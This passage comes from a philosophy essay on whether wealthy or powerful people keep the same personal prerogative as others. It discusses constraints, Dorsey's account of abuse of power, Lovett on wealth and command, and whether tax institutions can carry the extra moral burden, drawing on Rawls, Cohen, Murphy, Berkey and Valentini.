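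Scheffler replies that this shows only that a prerogative without constraints would conflict with our convictions, not why constraints hold. He never doubted that constraints were intuitively appealing. He is puzzled that a constraint against killing forbids a killing even when that killing would prevent five others just as bad. Defenders who follow Lazar may have an answer, since he bases the constraint and the prerogative on the same idea, but those who rely only on the personal point of view do not, because a person's attachment to their own life doesn't explain why they may not end someone else's.

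If there are constraints, they apply to everyone but forbid much more of what a powerful person could do. Ada has no way to poison a reservoir or have a journalist arrested, so forbidding these acts takes no options from her, though it does take some from a president. Constraints can therefore restrict the president far more than Ada without giving the president's interests any less weight. The president can also usually comply by doing nothing, so constraints don't take away her free evenings, as a limit on how much good she may leave undone would.

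However, constraints can't forbid every small harm. If people were never allowed to harm others even slightly for their own ends, Ada couldn't light her stove and Parfit's commuter couldn't drive to work. A workable constraint would forbid only serious harm to a person, so it might not apply to Ben's smoke, which may harm each neighbour only a little. Capable people can do a great deal of harm overall by harming many people slightly, which Ada can't, so a defender would also need something like a cap on total harm.

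Constraints also don't require anyone to do good, so the specialist who stays at home breaks none of them. They address the worry about what powerful people might do, but not the objection that those people do too little for others.

### Can a personal cost outweigh a constraint?

If a large enough personal sacrifice can excuse someone from obeying a constraint, as well as from helping, constraints restrict powerful people less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the views that such a sacrifice can excuse someone from every constraint, from none, or only from some.

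If personal costs always count, they weigh against constraints as well as the duty to help, but constraints are harder to outweigh. Suppose nobody may kill an innocent person unless it saves a hundred lives, and a woman's permission to save herself is as strong as her duty to save ten others. She may never kill merely to save herself, because ten is less than a hundred. But she may kill to save ninety people if she is one of them.

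Avoiding a personal loss might alone justify breaking a weaker constraint, such as the one against lying. This would favour anyone with a lot to lose. If telling the truth would mean an awkward afternoon for Ada but the end of a minister's career, the minister might be free to lie when Ada was not. A defender who accepts this still lets people's power affect what they may do to others.

Other philosophers, including Thomson, Victor Tadros and Helen Frowe, hold that a loss to oneself never counts against a constraint on harming others. Saving enough lives might justify a killing, but it makes no difference whether the killer's own life is among them. If this view is right, having more to gain or lose can't give a person permission to harm others, which is what a defender of an undiminished prerogative needs.

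One can use Kagan's objection against this answer by asking why a personal sacrifice should count against a duty to help but not against a duty not to harm. A possible reply is that a prerogative gives people a special say over their own lives. A man's say over his own arm explains why he may keep it, but gives him no say over anyone else's arm. This reply suits Woollard's account, which is about what belongs to people, better than Scheffler's.

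In some emergencies, it is hard to accept that a person may never infringe another's rights. Suppose someone throws a heavy man off a cliff, and he will crush a woman at the bottom unless she destroys him with a ray gun. He is innocent and didn't choose to fall, so he seems to have kept his right not to be killed. Many people still think she may fire. In an interview published by the Carnegie Council, the philosopher Jonathan Quong says that she has an agent-relative permission to infringe the falling man's rights. But he denies that she may grab a bystander and use his body as a shield, and he reports that everyone he has spoken to about such cases agrees.

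So perhaps what a person stands to lose counts against some constraints but not others. According to the encyclopedia, this explanation would be stronger if the falling man were also allowed to shoot the woman to stop her, and an onlooker were not allowed to take either side. The permission would then seem to come from each person's special concern for his or her own life. It is hard to say which constraints this concern can outweigh. Supporters often say that it cannot outweigh the constraint against killing someone as a means, but the woman with the ray gun intends the falling man's death.

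Some supporters of personal prerogatives think that a person may divert a runaway trolley away from herself even though it will kill a bystander. Powerful people have no more at stake in such cases than anyone else, since everyone has only one life to lose, but they are more often able to redirect the danger. Suppose a flood is about to drown a mayor, and she can order the town's engineers to open a gate that will send the water towards a farmer instead. Even if a private citizen standing by the gate would be allowed to open it to save himself, it is doubtful that the mayor may give the order. The town put her in charge of its flood defences to protect the town, and she would be using them to save herself at a resident's expense.

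### Power that comes with a position

Dorsey's *Abuse of Power* (2025) defines abuse of power in a way that explains what is wrong with the mayor's order. The definition covers power that people have over others because of a social practice, such as government, employment, medicine or sport. People abuse this power when they use it in a way they can't reasonably expect to serve the purpose of the relationship it comes from.

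Dorsey's main example is Rod Blagojevich, who as governor of Illinois had to fill Barack Obama's Senate seat after Obama won the presidency. Investigators said he tried to sell the seat to the highest bidder. On Dorsey's account, a governor has power over his constituents so that the state will be run efficiently and according to its constitution, and auctioning a seat doesn't serve that purpose.

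The definition applies regardless of how much power someone has. A baseball umpire who refuses to call strikes until the pitcher bribes him abuses his power as clearly as a governor does. The definition doesn't depend on selfishness either. An employer who makes an employee embezzle money for the employer's friend abuses her power, but a politician who makes every decision in order to win re-election may not, since governing well is usually a way to win votes. A defender of prerogatives can therefore allow officials ordinary ambitions, as long as they use the office for its intended purpose.

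Dorsey also distinguishes abuse of power from wrongdoing. A senator who pushes for unjust tax cuts acts wrongly but doesn't abuse her power. In another example, an employee won't let his child have a routine, life-saving treatment, so his employer threatens him with a bad performance review until he agrees. The employer abuses her power, but Dorsey thinks she acts permissibly and may even be required to make the threat. He still sees a reason against the threat, since offering the employee $2,000 instead would be better. He argues that this reason exists because people can fairly expect those with power over them to use it only for its proper purpose.

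This reason isn't as strict as a constraint. If a child's life can outweigh it, a critic might ask whether the governor's own profit could too, once he gives that profit ten times the weight. A defender can answer that the governor's interests shouldn't get extra weight here, because a prerogative protects his own life, and the power to appoint senators isn't part of that life. He can resign or go home at six, but the powers he uses in office belong to the people of Illinois.

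Dorsey's principle also restricts only how people use their power. It requires them to keep to the power's purpose when they use it, but doesn't settle whether they have to use it. A finance minister who goes home early may be neglecting her job, but she isn't abusing her power over anyone. So this limit, like a constraint, doesn't require her to give up her evenings.

### Money and command

Dorsey's definition is harder to apply to a billionaire, because money doesn't come with a particular purpose. Lovett (2025), in *Wealth, Power, and Equality*, argues that money still gives its owner power over other people. A rich man can pay others to guard him or build him rockets, and the richer he is, the more he can offer.

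Lovett distinguishes the power to affect how well other people's lives go from the power to affect what they do. The capability that defenders and critics of prerogatives usually discuss is mostly the first kind. A specialist who finds a cure, for example, can change thousands of lives without telling anybody what to do. Lovett doesn't need to choose between the two, because wealth provides both, but a defender of prerogatives has good reason to distinguish them.

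Lovett describes a doctor who discovers the only cure for a patient's fatal illness and will supply it only if the patient becomes his servant. Lovett uses this example to argue that a person can have power over someone just by being able to improve his life. But it also shows how someone can use a capability to command others. A doctor who wants his evenings free might have the same cure, but he isn't using it to rule another person. Even if the patient's need doesn't require him to give up his evenings, the doctor who wants a servant can't appeal to the same prerogative, because he wants a say over the patient's life. He also can't easily defend withholding the cure, since he would lose very little by handing it over.

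Lovett compares the relationship between rich and poor to that between lords and peasants. He thinks people have a right not to be under someone else's unequal power. They can waive this right, as patients do when they visit a doctor, but nobody waived it when Jeff Bezos became rich. Lovett concludes that only complete equality of wealth would fully solve the problem, and that there is reason to reduce the largest fortunes even if nobody else gets the money. Banning political donations and restricting lobbying would do much to stop rich people from buying influence over the government, but the rich could still pay others to do what they want.

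If Lovett is right, Ben should lose his fortune, but nothing follows about how much weight he may give his own interests, and he could still spend Sunday in bed. The argument may go too far. Lovett accepts that anyone who has more money than someone else has objectionable power over them, and he is inclined to say the same of unusually persuasive people. Taxes can't redistribute eloquence, so his reasoning would make some talents objectionable in themselves, and a defender of undiminished prerogatives could no longer restrain command without also objecting to capability. It seems more plausible that an offer becomes a command when the other person needs it too badly to refuse. A comfortable dentist can refuse if Elon Musk offers her a fortune to be his bodyguard for the day, but someone about to lose his home may have to say yes.

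A defender can make better use of Lovett's point that people have less power over others if they would suffer greatly for using it. A legislator has less power over citizens who can vote her out. A strong man has little power over his weaker neighbour if the police will arrest him for pushing the neighbour around, though he is as strong as ever and can still spend his Saturdays lifting weights.

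## Can institutions carry the extra burden so that personal latitude stays fixed?

Police can restrain a strong man without taking up his free time, and many political philosophers hope that taxes can do something similar with Ben's fortune. If public institutions collect enough from people like him to relieve serious need, he can pay his taxes and otherwise live as freely as Ada does. Philosophers call this a division of moral labour between institutions and individuals.

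### Rawls, Nagel and Scheffler

Rawls held that principles of justice apply to the basic structure of society, which includes the constitution, the legal forms of property, the organisation of the economy and, in some form, the family. They don't apply directly to what people do within that structure. On this view, the aim of making the worst-off as well off as possible should guide legislators when they write the tax code and voters when they choose legislators, but people don't have to consult it when choosing a job or buying furniture.

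In *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1977), Rawls argued that fair dealings between individuals can gradually add up to an unfair result. Even if every sale and bequest is honest, wealth may collect in a few families until other people's children have no fair chance. A conscientious parent can't prevent this by adjusting her will, because she would have to estimate how everybody's bequests will affect the next generation. Rawls wanted laws and taxes to correct the problem, so that people could pursue their own ends "secure in the knowledge that elsewhere in the social system" the corrections were being made.

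Nagel, in *Equality and Partiality* (1991), proposed meeting the most serious impartial claims through institutions, so that someone who has done her part as a citizen can pursue her other aims "with a good conscience". He had defended part of this idea in a 1975 critique of Nozick, where he wrote that deciding to give voluntarily is so difficult that it may be unreasonable to insist on it, but that it can still be right to make people support the poor through automatic taxation.

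Giving voluntarily may also be a bigger sacrifice than paying the same amount in tax. If a tax takes $100,000 from every rich family in a city, their relative positions stay the same, but a family that gives up $100,000 alone may lose a house or a school place to its neighbours. Berkey (2012), in *Against Moderate Morality*, denies that this worry about falling behind excuses well-off people from giving.

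In "The Division of Moral Labour" (2005), Scheffler presents the proposal as a way of accommodating diverse values, and denies that it is a justification for economic self-interest. Friendship and parenthood have their own norms, and a mother who treated her daughter as one claimant among millions would violate them. These norms can also be demanding, so people may not end up with lighter burdens overall. Berkey replies that concern for these values is hard to separate from economic self-interest, because parents who want to do their best for a child often want to spend money on her, perhaps on an exclusive private school.

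Nagel himself doubted that the plan would work. He foresaw no institutions that would satisfy both standpoints, and he feared that any that came close would take over so much of people's lives as to amount to mobilising them.

### Two incomes and one tax schedule

Suppose a state taxes nothing on the first $20,000 of income and 40 per cent of everything above it. Ada earns $40,000 and pays $8,000. Ben earns $400,000 and pays $152,000. He pays nineteen times as much as she does, but neither has to tell the state what they do with the rest. If Ben gave up his factory to keep bees for $40,000 a year, he would pay $8,000 like Ada. An endowment tax would still tax him on the income he had turned down.

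Another question is whether Ben is morally permitted to keep the $248,000. On the logarithmic curve, and with a weight of ten, he may keep a dollar unless it could go to someone with less than an eleventh of his income, or about $22,500. If the taxes pay for an income floor of $25,000, nobody is that poor, and Ben may keep everything he has left. Without the floor, there might be a great many people on $10,000, and he would have to keep giving until he was down to $110,000. Ada may keep her $32,000 in both cases.

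So institutions can protect Ben's latitude without changing the weight given to his interests. They meet the needs that his money would otherwise have met, which reduces the shortfall when he spends it on himself.

The same can be true of time. If a hospital trains enough specialists and puts them on a rota, patients who arrive on one specialist's night off will see a colleague, and the absent specialist would add little by coming in. Miklós and Tanyi (2024), in *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, point out that institutions also save people from having to decide repeatedly. Someone who has to consider a donation several times a day can't get on with her life, even if each donation is trivial, but a monthly deduction from her salary spares her those decisions.

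Institutions can do much less to relieve people whom nobody can replace. A government could have taxed other Australians to pay James Harrison for his time, but it couldn't have collected his antibodies from them.

### One set of principles or two?

In *Institutions and the Demands of Justice* (1998), Liam Murphy rejects "dualism", his name for the view that different basic principles apply to institutions and to individuals. Suppose Ben's country taxes the rich far too lightly. On the dualist view, he ought to support a higher tax, but justice doesn't require him to give anything to the people the tax would have helped. If the reason for the tax is that those people are hungry, it is hard to see why their hunger should give Ben a reason to vote for the tax but no reason to give them money himself. Murphy suspects that dualism appeals to people mainly because it is less demanding, and he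 argues that this doesn't justify it.

Miklós and Tanyi are consequentialists, so they accept that one standard of rightness applies to everyone. They reply that people can share a standard without all making decisions by it. Someone who follows the law, ordinary morality and the duties of her job will usually do more good than someone who tries to work out for herself which act would have the best outcome. This reply preserves the division of labour, but it gives Ben only the kind of latitude that Mill allowed, which lasts as long as it is useful. Miklós and Tanyi accept that people must sometimes give directly to charities that do a lot of good at little cost to the donor.

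But a defender of prerogatives doesn't need dualism. The rule that let Ben keep his $248,000 applied to him personally, and the floor made it easy to satisfy. Murphy's objection defeats the claim that Ben has no further responsibility for justice once he has paid his taxes. It is compatible with the view that he has a personal duty to people in need, limited by a prerogative, and that good institutions usually discharge most of that duty for him.

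### Cohen on the choices behind the tax rate

On Rawls's view, if the basic structure is just and everyone obeys its rules, whatever distribution results is just. Cohen objected that this would mean generosity can't make a society more just, even when it makes people more equal. He thought a just society also needed an ethos, a shared concern for equality that guides people's choices within the rules.

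The tax schedule shows why he thought so. If the rate rose to 60 per cent and Ben went on working as before, he would pay $228,000. But suppose he would instead cut his hours, earn $200,000 and pay $108,000. A government that wants to raise as much as possible for the worst-off will then leave the rate at 40 per cent and collect $152,000. The worst-off lose $76,000 because of how Ben would respond. Cohen's complaint about the doctor who would rather garden has the same basis. Ada's response hardly affects the budget, because even at 60 per cent she would owe $12,000. The most capable people can therefore influence the rules that are supposed to settle what they owe.

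Cohen also disputed Rawls's reason for singling out the basic structure, which was that it profoundly affects people's prospects from the start of their lives. Families do that too, and a family consists largely of how its members choose to treat one another. Cohen argued that if principles of justice apply to whatever has such profound effects, they must cover many personal choices.

The philosopher Joshua Cohen (2002) argues that Rawls and his critic are closer than they look, because Rawls expected just institutions to shape people's characters and ambitions. Scheffler (2006), in *Is the Basic Structure Basic?*, denies that Rawls's restriction leads to little redistribution or to unchecked selfishness. Both replies are fair to Rawls, but a society with good tax laws can still contain people who use their importance to get those laws weakened. A defender of prerogatives can concede this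 to Rawls's critic. Ben may cut his hours because he wants the time, but he may not threaten to cut them to get a lower tax rate.

### Berkey's society of ten

Berkey argues that confining justice to institutions can't keep the demands on individuals moderate. He imagines a society of ten people, each of whom needs 4 units of resources for a fulfilling life. One has nothing, two have 1 unit each, two have 2, two have 3, two have 8 and one has 22. If the richest person gave 3 units to the one with nothing, and someone with 8 gave 3 to someone with 1, the society would surely be less unjust, even though no law had changed.

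Berkey thinks that people who apply justice only to the basic structure overlook one reason it matters, which is that people's lives go badly without it. He also holds that wherever there is injustice, people must collectively have obligations that would end it if everyone met them. When institutions don't act, those obligations have to fall on somebody.

The extra burden might fall entirely on the richest. Raising everyone to 4 units takes 16, which the person with 22 could provide alone. But he would be left with 6, while the two people with 8 kept everything. This would be hard to justify without arguing that resources should be more equal in general, and then the people with 8 would have to contribute too. Berkey makes the same point about the super-rich in the United States, and adds that ending deprivation there would take a large percentage of their income. He concludes that ordinary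 well-off people owe far more than they suppose.

Berkey's argument gives no reason to put less weight on a capable person's interests than on anyone else's. The richest of the ten owes the most because he has the most to spare. But if Berkey is right, a person's latitude depends on how well the institutions around her work.

### When institutions fail

Rawls did provide for unjust societies. He thought everyone had a natural duty to comply with just institutions and to help establish them where they are missing, "at least when this can be done without too much cost". This proviso limits how much a person must sacrifice, and the limit is the same for a clerk as for a president.

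Valentini (2021), in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, argues that the natural duty of justice requires less of people the more widely others ignore it. She imagines John, a British shopkeeper who wants to do his share towards reform and would have to put off refurbishing his shop to pay for it. Reform needs a critical mass of supporters, and John can be almost certain that it won't get one. His money would be wasted, so justice doesn't require him to spend it. But he can then afford to give more to a charity such as Oxfam, and Valentini thinks beneficence requires him to, even though nobody has a right to his gift.

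John's excuse is that he can't make a difference. The owner of a television network might be able to win over the critical mass by herself, and then she wouldn't have that excuse. When institutions fail, everyone's latitude shrinks somewhat, because there is more unmet need that their time and money could relieve. It shrinks most for people who can repair the institutions.

In *Limitarianism, Institutionalism, and Justice* (2022), Berkey reaches a similar conclusion about people with what Robeyns calls surplus money. Berkey argues that if the state doesn't tax this money away, its owners must redirect it themselves, because the same reasons would justify the tax and the gift.

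Miklós and Tanyi are more optimistic about the demands of reform. They accept that building an institution is harder than maintaining one, and that a few people usually bear the burden while the benefits spread across society. But in countries that already work fairly well, they expect reform to come in small steps with many people helping. In failed states, an individual's efforts will probably be futile, so individuals have no general duty to make them. Private generosity can also backfire, as critics say happened when foreign-funded health projects drew staff away from public hospitals. They conclude that direct efforts to solve such problems are either ineffective, and so not required, or effective and not systematically too burdensome.

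This may be true of most people but not of a few. Suppose a finance minister in a poor country has an even chance of creating an honest tax office if she works fourteen hours a day for ten years. Her efforts would be both effective and extremely burdensome. Miklós and Tanyi suggest that the easier life people lead under good institutions can balance the earlier burden. They acknowledge that this depends on how soon the improvement comes, and the minister might not live to enjoy it.

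### Paying the tax that ought to exist

The defender's best answer draws on Murphy's later book, *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). Murphy argues that utilitarianism is unfair to people who do their part, because it gives them more to do whenever others don't. He treats beneficence as a collective project in which nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone complied.

Suppose Ben's country ought to tax income above $20,000 at 40 per cent but taxes it at 20. Ben pays the government $76,000 and should give another $76,000 to the people the missing tax would have helped. Ada pays $4,000 and should give another $4,000. Ben then has $248,000 left, as he would under just laws, and he is equally free to spend it as he likes, even if every other rich person gives nothing. On this proposal, a capable person pays more because a fair schedule would charge her more, and her latitude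 stays fixed even though the institutions have failed.

The proposal has a practical weakness: no legislature has settled the fair schedule, so Ben has to work it out himself and will be tempted to guess low.

It is also hard on people whose helpers don't turn up. Valentini discusses an example from the philosopher David Miller, in which five people are drowning in a lake and five bystanders could each save one. Suppose four of them do so and the fifth walks away. The four have done their fair shares, but if one of them could easily go back in, hardly anyone would say that she may let the last person drown. Valentini agrees that beneficence requires her to go, and even thinks that forcing her could be justified, as long as whoever did so apologised and she was compensated, ideally by the man who left. So a defender has to allow an exception for easy rescues. A critic will then ask why the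 exception doesn't cover the people on $10,000, whom Ben could help for as long as his income is above $110,000. A ceiling on total sacrifice would answer the critic, but would leave some of those people without help.

Paying a missing tax doesn't settle what the finance minister should do, because her country needs her work more than her money. A defender should concede that her latitude shrinks much more than a clerk's. The defender can still insist that the job have an end, and that others share it by lending staff, paying properly and training a successor. The minister would be working towards an office that can run without her. Once it does, she can have her evenings back, because her staying at home will make little difference to anyone else.
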